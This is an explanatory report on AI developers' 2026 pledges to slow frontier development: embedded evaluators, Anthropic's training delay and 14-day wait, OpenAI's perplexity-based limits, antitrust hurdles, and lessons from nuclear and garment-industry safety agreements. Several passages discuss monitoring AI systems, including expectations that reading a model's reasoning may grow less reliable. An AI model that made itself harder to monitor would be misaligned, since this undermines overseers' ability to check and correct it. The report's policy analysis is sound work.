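On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new essays within hours of each other. The table covers the sequence from July to that day.

| Company | Undertook itself | Urged on others, or supported |
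|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model; a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | A federal law with five elements, including a wait of 60 to 90 days; common limits among companies in democratic countries |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators; publication of its perplexity scores | Common limits on capability, with proof of safeguards before any company passes them |
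| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific reported | Hassabis supported Amodei's September plan |
| xAI | Nothing specific reported | Musk supported pacing, mainly by withholding releases |
| Meta | Nothing specific reported | Some employees signed the July statement |

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also made a more sweeping promise in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment. But they gave no test for when control would be lost, so outsiders can't check whether they are keeping the promise.

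### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access like that of its staff. Amodei compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. External evaluators who receive only a finished model cannot tell whether a company stopped a training run or followed its own rules during one, but embedded evaluators have a much better chance of finding out.

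Anthropic had its first embedded evaluators by 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

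Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators on the middle level receive less information but may publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. Those on the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The company also has an early-stage partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

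These terms followed a dispute over outside reviews. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. METR responded by proposing that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose any limits on access. Anthropic has since conceded a good deal on publication. But unlike banks, which cannot choose their supervisors, the companies still choose their evaluators.

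In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises the commitment but thinks the companies have fallen short of real employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect. The exclusion of model architecture from that access supports his view. Anthropic says that before it uses important algorithmic advances in training, it now checks whether they would make a model harder to monitor. Evaluators who can't see the architecture would struggle to confirm the result of that check.

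OpenAI does not appear to have announced any evaluators working inside the company on comparable terms. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. The September exchange partly supports him, since OpenAI matched the promise almost at once. By early December, though, only Anthropic was known to have carried it out.

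### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond evaluation and described steps that slow Anthropic's own work. The company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities by learning to predict text. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

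Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time for safety and security work. It moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is now moving more than 100 others. It built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But he acknowledged in the notes to his essay that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

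The most pointed criticism comes from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches. According to the post, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. The company also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. It kept releasing products during the same months, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay on 30 November.

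The same blog provides the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed it in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, which stated that the company had recently chosen to postpone pre-training by more than a month. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so this disclosure carries more legal weight than an essay. It does not show how long the delay will last or how Anthropic will use the time, though METR's staff could in principle report on both.

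The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making later models more capable. Without the wait, Anthropic could use a new model to develop its successor immediately, and each generation would shorten the time to the next. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic will have to decide which projects qualify, which is hard because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

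Two weeks is far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. Anthropic released models on 9 November, 48 days after Opus 5.5. If all of these models had counted as advances, a 14-day wait would have ended well before the November release, but a 60-day wait would not have. Amodei presents the shorter period as a start that Anthropic may lengthen. He wants Congress to impose the longer wait on all companies because one that waited 90 days alone would give its rivals most of the benefit.

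### OpenAI's proposed limits and the perplexity measure

OpenAI proposed limits on how capable models may become, while Amodei focused on how quickly companies use them. Altman and Brockman set out two principles: that there should be changing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. For the first threshold, they proposed that companies demonstrate safeguards for monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

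Companies would need a common measure to share a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it was not trained on. At each step, researchers record the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average.

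Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of one half in one place and one quarter in another. The two values of −ln *p* are 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.04, so the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

The table lists the scores Pachocki disclosed. The middle column converts them into the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

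| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | More than 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

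Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to reading a model's written reasoning, a method he expects to become less reliable. He argues that companies cannot foresee which abilities will appear at a given score, so testing only for known dangers could miss new ones. He also expects that AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pre-training as soon as 2027, faster than researchers could improve monitoring.

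The first weakness he lists is that the measure is hard to compare between companies. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. If a company trained on a larger share of code, its model would predict code better without necessarily being more capable. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal codebase, which other companies and regulators cannot use to test models.

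Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with values of −ln *p* that total 200 for each. If one company's system splits the passage into 250 tokens, its model scores 0.8 per token, while a model whose system splits it into 200 scores 1.0. Researchers could correct for this by measuring per character. Differences in training data would be harder to correct, because a fair test would need text that represents every company's training mixture but that none of them has trained on.

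Perplexity also misses progress made after pre-training, especially in step-by-step reasoning, which greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its score. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity, and a limit would have to rely heavily on them.

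Google DeepMind researchers told reporters that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity on social media, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to counting computing power, because companies now gain much of their speed by using computers more efficiently. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations does not account for those efficiency gains.

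Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Pachocki also left the monitoring milestone for later discussion.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be unlawful

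Competition law is an obstacle to the agreements that Amodei and Pachocki want. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification.

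An agreed pause would affect customers much as a cartel's limit on output does, even though the companies' motive would be safety. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other not to release a new model for six months, their customers would have to make do with older models, and neither company would need to fear losing customers to the other.

Felstead doubts that safety would be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger and called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An AI company could reply that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought its products, and a court might be more sympathetic to that argument.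 Its lawyers would still have to warn it of years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause, as Felstead shows with a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
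2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, responding only to public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, mutual notification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement.

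| | *Coordinated Pausing* | Anthropic's delay | OpenAI's proposed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Anthropic judges its own safeguards insufficient | A model reaches an agreed level of capability |
| Who stops | Its developer and others with similar models | Anthropic | Every company that has agreed |
| When work resumes | The models meet defined safety thresholds | Anthropic is satisfied, in January at the earliest | Companies reach a monitoring milestone, not yet specified |
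| Who checks | Depends on the version; a shared auditor in one | Anthropic, with METR's staff on site | Not specified |
| Risk under US competition law | Low if voluntary, high if agreed | Low | High if companies bind one another |

Because Anthropic acts alone, its delay and 14-day wait are the easiest kind of restraint to defend in court, but they also leave its competitors free to continue. OpenAI's limits would cover more companies but would need the kind of agreement that carries the most legal risk. Altman has suggested that the signatories of the White House accord could discuss perplexity, since they have already agreed to develop common standards. Doing so would be much safer than agreeing to stop at a certain score, and the non-binding accord could not protect them if they went further.

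Several remedies are available, none of them quick:

- **Guidance.** The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would judge under the rule of reason. Both agencies have opened a joint inquiry into cooperation between competitors, and several submissions raised AI safety. Anthropic has also asked for such guidance. But guidance would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.
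- **A safe harbour.** Congress could exempt narrowly defined safety cooperation. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests copying the antitrust exemption that already lets companies share information about cyber threats.
- **A legal duty to stop.** If a statute required every frontier developer to halt at specified thresholds, companies that complied would be obeying the law, not conspiring.

Felstead considers the legal duty the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term. He also opposes any general exemption, since a few large companies already dominate the industry and could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

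Amodei has moved towards the same conclusion. In September he wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while lawmakers worked. In November he proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of development. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. Such a law would address the obstacles posed by competition law and by rivals who refuse to join. OpenAI's November essay leaves the standards to the companies and gives governments no particular role.

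### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the companies calling for rules are seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation in their own favour, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. In October 2025, before any of the slowdown pledges, the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Jack Clark of Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

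The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* repeated the charge in September 2026, after Amodei's first essay. It argued that stricter regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors, and that readers should be wary when someone with so much money at stake asks for such rules.

Albergotti replied that Clark and Amodei were sincere, and that the dispute with Sacks was a real disagreement about whether AI would soon learn to improve itself. But a company can sincerely favour a rule that also helps it, so the content of the proposals is a better guide. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that wanted protection from regulation would more likely ask for limits on state laws and on its own liability.

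Some of his proposals fit the charge better than others. Mandatory audits and embedded evaluators would cost a small developer proportionally more than Anthropic, unless the law exempted smaller companies, as SB 53 largely does. A waiting period would mostly constrain the leading developers, who have the newest models, and give others time to catch up.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Amodei asks for too little and never explains why he believes Anthropic can build superintelligence safely. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it. Amodei has called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible.

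### The developers outside the pledges

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have made specific new promises in this debate. Google DeepMind and xAI offered support through their chief executives. No comparable pledge has been reported from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

Amodei had not invited Chinese companies, so their absence was not exactly a refusal. His second step covers only companies in democratic countries, and he combined the plan with support for tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. A Chinese developer joining afterwards would have been backing a plan that state media had condemned.

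The absence of Chinese developers limits how long the Americans can wait without losing their lead. Amodei estimates that American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a six-week delay would use up about a tenth to a quarter of that lead. By AISI's comparison of cyber skills alone, the same delay could use up about a third of the lead.

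Amodei's plan deals with the Chinese companies only in its third step, which is up to governments. By the end of November, he could point to one result there, which was that the White House had moved towards setting up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

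## Agreements signed by companies in nuclear exports and garment factories

Rival companies had signed international safety agreements well before AI developers did. In 2011 the main exporters of nuclear reactors adopted a voluntary code that, like the Seoul commitments, has few signatories and no legal force. In 2013 clothing brands signed a contract with trade unions to make factories in Bangladesh safer, and the unions later used it to take two brands to arbitration.

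### The nuclear exporters' principles

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, first convened the reactor vendors in October 2008. Jessica Mathews, then its president, said it did so because few binding international rules covered nuclear exports, apart from those against the spread of weapons, and the rules bound states, not companies (Carnegie Endowment, *Announcing the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, 2011). A vendor could obey all these rules and still sell a reactor to a country without a competent safety regulator.

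Eleven companies took part in seven rounds of talks on the Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct. They had finished the text by the autumn of 2010, but the Fukushima accident in March 2011 delayed the announcement, according to the Japanese nuclear industry's association (JAIF, 2020). Carnegie presented the principles on 15 September 2011.

The Carnegie Endowment's launch page lists ten vendors: AREVA, ATMEA, Atomstroyexport, Candu Energy, GE Hitachi, Hitachi-GE, Korea Electric Power Company, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Toshiba and Westinghouse. They came from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Carnegie's press release gives the number as nine, perhaps because GE Hitachi and Hitachi-GE are sister firms. The list had grown to twelve by 2016, according to Carnegie's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*.

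None of the twelve was Chinese. China's State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation sent an observer to a review meeting in Toronto in 2013 while it considered joining, but it never appeared on the list of signatories. Similarly, several leading Chinese AI developers have not signed the Seoul commitments.

### What the reactor vendors promised

In the January 2015 edition of their principles, the Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters (2015) describe them as voluntary and say they "create no legal duty". The companies promise good-faith efforts in six areas: safety, security, environmental protection, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation and ethics.

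Before signing a contract, a vendor must make "a reasonable judgment" that the customer's country has a nuclear regulator and supporting industry, or is developing them. The vendor expects the country to join a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, before the plant starts operating. The vendors promise to design plants to the safety requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They also aim for contracts that provide safety documents at least as rigorous as those they would provide at home.

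The vendors design each plant around the customer country's official description of the attackers the plant must withstand. They also judge whether the country has joined, or will soon join, the treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage.

Under the non-proliferation terms, nuclear vendors may export only as their own countries' laws allow. A vendor that learns of a serious concern about material it has supplied must tell its government and, where appropriate, the other vendors. If a customer country tests a nuclear weapon or withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the vendor must follow its government's instructions.

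Some of these promises also benefit the vendors. For example, a customer country can meet the principle on compensation by making the plant's operator exclusively liable for an accident, which protects the company that built the reactor. Other promises mostly repeat existing duties, such as obeying export law. The principles add most on safety, because no international rule required a company to examine its customer's regulator before selling.

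### How the vendors reviewed themselves

The vendors met regularly to report on their progress and revise the text, which they did six times between December 2011 and October 2014. The Carnegie Endowment's *World's Leading Nuclear Power Plant Exporting Companies Hold Fourth Meeting* (2013) describes the Toronto meeting, where companies presented their own work, heard suggestions from former and serving regulators, and added a reference to a document on safety culture. They also updated the guidelines that kept the meetings within competition law, which now worries AI developers. Rivals could therefore discuss safety regularly, but they discussed good practice and did not agree to limit output.

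The announcement lists seven vendors as attending, not including AREVA, Korea Electric Power or Westinghouse, and does not assess any company's compliance. The principles provide for no inspector or penalty. They also don't require a vendor to publish its judgement of a customer country, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company ever turned down a sale because of the principles.

Carnegie had planned to hand daily operation to the vendors after December 2011, but it was still chairing the meetings in 2013 and suspended the project in 2016. The agreement had depended heavily on Carnegie, which was neither a signatory nor a government.

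### The draft that became the Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,000 people. Unions and brands agreed on the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh within three weeks, partly because they already had a draft. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group that helped to write the Accord, says the clothing company Gap contributed to that draft. Gap refused to sign the draft in October 2012 and chose to monitor factories itself.

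The early signatories included two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by the body that now runs the programme, puts the number of companies that signed first at 40, while WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020) puts it at 43. By July 2015, 220 companies had signed.

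### How the Accord bound brands and factories

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) gave unions and companies equal numbers of seats on a steering committee. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not work for a company, union or factory, and it could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

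The rest of the system worked as follows:

1. The inspector's staff examined each factory that supplied a signatory, with the aim of completing the initial inspections within two years.
2. The inspector sent a report to the factory, the brands and the workers' representatives within two weeks, and published it within six weeks at most, together with any repair plan.
3. Brands required the factory to make the repairs by fixed deadlines.
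4. If the factory refused, the brands that bought from it warned it and finally stopped buying.

A factory that failed could lose its business with all the signatory brands, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. This penalty was severe once 220 brands had signed, and it could be imposed without a court.

The brands also agreed to negotiate prices and other terms that made repairs affordable, and to pay for the programme in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. In a study of the inspection regime, James, Miles and colleagues (2018) describe research holding that the success of private safety schemes depends on whether they change how buyers purchase. A brand that demanded new fire doors while cutting the prices it paid factories would have made those repairs harder to fund.

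### What the inspectors found

The Clean Clothes Campaign reported, some time after 2018, that inspectors had found more than 100,000 fire, electrical and building hazards and that factories had fixed 89 per cent of them. It compared this with 400 factories that the Bangladeshi government supervised, where 346 had completed less than 20 per cent of their repairs and two had completed between 21 and 40 per cent. There was no information on the other 52.

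The size of the gap suggests that the Accord made a difference, but the comparison is not controlled. Factories that supplied large international brands may have had more money for repairs, and the campaign that praised the programme had helped to create it.

The programme has continued under later agreements. By 31 August 2026 it covered 1,759 factories in Bangladesh with 2.8 million workers, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. Inspectors had made more than 76,000 visits and recorded almost 294,000 safety problems, and average progress on repairs was 81 per cent. Inspectors had found many more problems since the earlier figure of 89 per cent, so the lower figure does not mean that factories became less safe.

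A gas cylinder explosion and fire at a factory in Ashulia killed workers on 20 September 2026. The International Accord acknowledged in its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* that hundreds of factories had still not fixed all the hazards inspectors had identified.

### Arbitration as a way to bind companies across borders

Arbitration is a private trial in which the parties choose the judges and agree in advance to accept the result. It suits agreements between organisations in different countries because national courts enforce foreign arbitration awards under a treaty called the New York Convention. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013), published on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog two days after the collapse, noted that the treaty would allow unions to enforce such an agreement in a company's home country.

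If a German brand let a supplier miss the deadline for installing fire doors, a union could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, and if the brand ignored their award, the union could ask a German court to enforce it. The union would not need the cooperation of Bangladesh's courts or proof that the brand had broken a German safety law. The factory had not signed the agreement, so the union could bring a claim only against the brand.

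IndustriALL and UNI used the procedure twice in 2016, against one brand in July and another in October. They argued that the brands had not made suppliers repair factories on time or negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable. In each case the three company representatives on the steering committee sided with the brand, or at least did not support the complaint, and the committee reached no decision on the merits.

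The brands argued that there was nothing to appeal because the committee had not made a decision. The tribunal rejected this argument in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). It held that it was enough for the committee to have investigated the complaints and formally recorded that it could not agree. If the brands had won, the companies' half of the committee could have blocked every case by voting against it.

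The order also shows a drafting fault in the arbitration clause. The brands called the clause so deficient that it might be unworkable, but they agreed to arbitrate under a standard set of United Nations rules "for the purposes of the current dispute only". A less cooperative company might have spent years contesting the clause.

Both brands settled before the main hearing, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second paid $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers, according to IndustriALL. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. The tribunal closed the cases in July 2018 after both brands had carried out their settlements, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

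The unions obtained money in about two years, but no ruling on whether the brands had broken the Accord or what "financially feasible" terms for suppliers would be. The tribunal also kept the brands' names secret, so customers could not react to the outcome. It did issue orders on document production, a power that critics of AI companies don't have when they ask whether a developer followed its safety framework. The 2018 version of the Accord partly fixed the clause by stating that the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague would administer future cases.

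### The dispute over renewal

The first Accord covered five years. In 2018 more than 190 companies signed a successor for three more, but the Bangladeshi government and factory owners resisted letting a foreign-run inspectorate stay longer, and the dispute reached the country's courts. The signatories had promised in the 2018 agreement to transfer the work to a national regulator once a credible one existed, but the government's record with its own 400 factories gave them reason to doubt that one did.

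The compromise was the RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body that took over inspections, training and complaints in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners have equal representation on its board. The Clean Clothes Campaign says the owners' share of control has made action against dangerous factories slower and less strict, and delayed a programme on boiler safety. The owners' share of running costs has risen from 30 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent in 2025 and 2026.

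The International Accord's *Bangladesh Agreement on Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* (2023), a contract under Dutch law, still sets out the brands' own duties. The international steering committee still enforces the contract against the brands and can withdraw its support from the council. The agreement expires on 31 December 2026. In September, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal.

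The government of Bangladesh had not signed the Accord, but the inspectors worked in the country and could not continue indefinitely without its consent. Arbitration in Europe could hold a brand to its promise, but it could not make the government let inspectors stay in Dhaka.

### The two agreements compared

| | Nuclear exporters' principles | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Ten vendors at launch, twelve by 2016 | At least 40 brands and ten trade unions at launch, 220 brands by 2015 |
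| Legal force | None | Binding contract |
| Inspection | None; vendors reported to one another | Independent inspectors, with published reports |
| Penalties | None | Factories could lose their customers; brands faced arbitration |
| Dependence on states | Treaties and export laws supplied the binding rules | Courts enforced awards; Bangladesh had to tolerate the inspectors |

The reactor vendors signed a weaker agreement than the garment brands, which accepted inspections and penalties. The vendors accepted neither, although there were far fewer of them, which made it easier to meet and agree on a text.

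The unions probably account for much of the difference. They wanted an enforceable contract, and after Rana Plaza the brands were under heavy public pressure to reach a deal with them. The reactor vendors negotiated mainly with one another, and Carnegie could only persuade them. The Seoul commitments resemble the nuclear principles in that companies made their promises to the public, and no specific party has the right to bring a claim.

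### Where the comparison with AI fails

The brands opened their suppliers' factories to inspection. The suppliers had to admit the engineers, let the safety inspector publish the reports, and carry out the repairs, while the Accord kept confidential which brand bought from which factory. The reactor vendors mostly promised to examine their customers' countries rather than themselves. A frontier developer that accepted an agreement like the Accord would have to open its own models, records and security systems. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what AI would need, but even there the company withholds the architecture of its models.

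The Accord's inspectors could also check buildings against established standards for fire, wiring and structural strength. No comparable standard exists for deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An arbitrator could easily determine whether a company had given an evaluator access to a model before its release, but would struggle to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. An enforceable AI agreement would therefore have to begin with procedures, such as access, notice periods and publication.

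A developer could legally sign a contract that gives an external evaluator 20 working days with each new model before release and requires arbitration if the developer breaks that promise. The United States and China have both joined the New York Convention, so the evaluator could in principle enforce an award against OpenAI or Zhipu in their home courts. However, courts may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with their country's public policy, and a government could object on that ground if it regards the model as a matter of national security.

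The slowness of arbitration is a harder problem. The garment cases took about two years, during which inspectors could return to the factories and repairs could still prevent a fire. Anthropic released two generations of models within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. By the time arbitrators ruled on whether a model had been released too early, it might be obsolete, and if the developer had published its weights, no award could retract them.

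The penalty that worked on factories, losing a brand's orders, has no obvious equivalent for AI developers either. A brand could move its orders to another supplier, but only a few companies can supply a frontier model. The closest counterparts to the brands are the firms that rent computing power or sell chips to the developers, and they would have to turn away some of their largest customers. Several of them, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also develop models themselves.

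The reactor vendors' weak agreement was tolerable partly because binding rules already covered their industry. National regulators license reactors, export laws control their sale, and IAEA inspectors check what happens to the nuclear material. Far fewer binding rules apply to an American AI developer not covered by the EU's AI Act or the new state laws, so its promises have less to back them up.

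## Whether agreements between companies can replace a treaty between states

Treaties back up the reactor vendors' principles, but no treaty limits how capable an AI model may become or requires inspections of the companies that build one. Governments could negotiate such a treaty, or they could rely on agreements between the companies instead.

### Who should sign

Nine months before the Seoul summit, the political analyst Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led Inflection AI, argued that companies should be "parties to international summits and signatories to any agreements on AI" (*The AI Power Paradox*, 2023). They reasoned that a handful of companies decide what the models can do and who may use them, while governments "neither understand nor control AI".

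An essay that Mustafa Suleyman co-wrote shortly after his company signed the 2023 White House commitments argues that companies should not replace states or have the same rights, because states act on behalf of their citizens. It says states should keep a final veto. The essay welcomes the White House commitments but calls them "no substitute" for binding national and international rules.

Bremmer and Suleyman proposed three international bodies:

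- a scientific panel, like the one on climate change, to assess the risks;
- an arrangement between the United States and China, policed by a third party, that would watch chips and data centres;
- a stability board to handle crises, which would deal directly with the largest companies and could have a dangerous open-source model taken down.

All three would depend on the authority of governments. At Seoul, governments followed the part of this advice that required least of them. They invited the companies and collected their signatures, but no binding international rules resulted. Inflection AI also signed, but it has never published the safety framework it promised.

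Bremmer's later work complicates the argument. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question* introduces his follow-up essay, whose subtitle refers to a "frightening fusion" of the power of technology companies and the state. If the two are merging, a company's signature adds less to its government's position than it seemed to in 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* raises a different worry, that companies could set safety standards that pre-empt or constrain later government action.

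*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gave the main role to states. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, "not firms or AI projects". The organization would check whether a country had adopted agreed standards for AI developers and data centres and could enforce them. The country's own regulator would deal with the companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them specialised chips. Two of the report's co-authors worked at Microsoft.

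This proposal assumes that the leading AI countries regulate their own developers. In 2023 Trager and colleagues thought it likely that national systems of licensing and liability would emerge within a few years. The EU has since given a regulator power over the most capable models. But the United States still has no federal law on frontier AI, so officials trying to certify it today would find little to assess.

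The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which each state would prohibit the development of superintelligence within its borders. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council, and each would have a veto.

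The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would begin at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. It would have prohibited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. No company has offered to give up its main business, so only governments could impose such a limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and they suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. The drawbacks they list include lost benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead and the risk that inspections leak secrets.

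Other recent work also focuses on states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes company commitments from its survey because the company that issues one "holds no governance mandate". It makes an exception for commitments that carry a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes a company that follows them complies.

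None of these writers argues that companies can replace a treaty. They disagree about whether companies should sign alongside states, as Bremmer and Suleyman want, or only obey rules that states have agreed on.

### What governments have asked for

China's foreign ministry rejected a company-led solution on 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He wanted the United Nations to play the main role. Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September.

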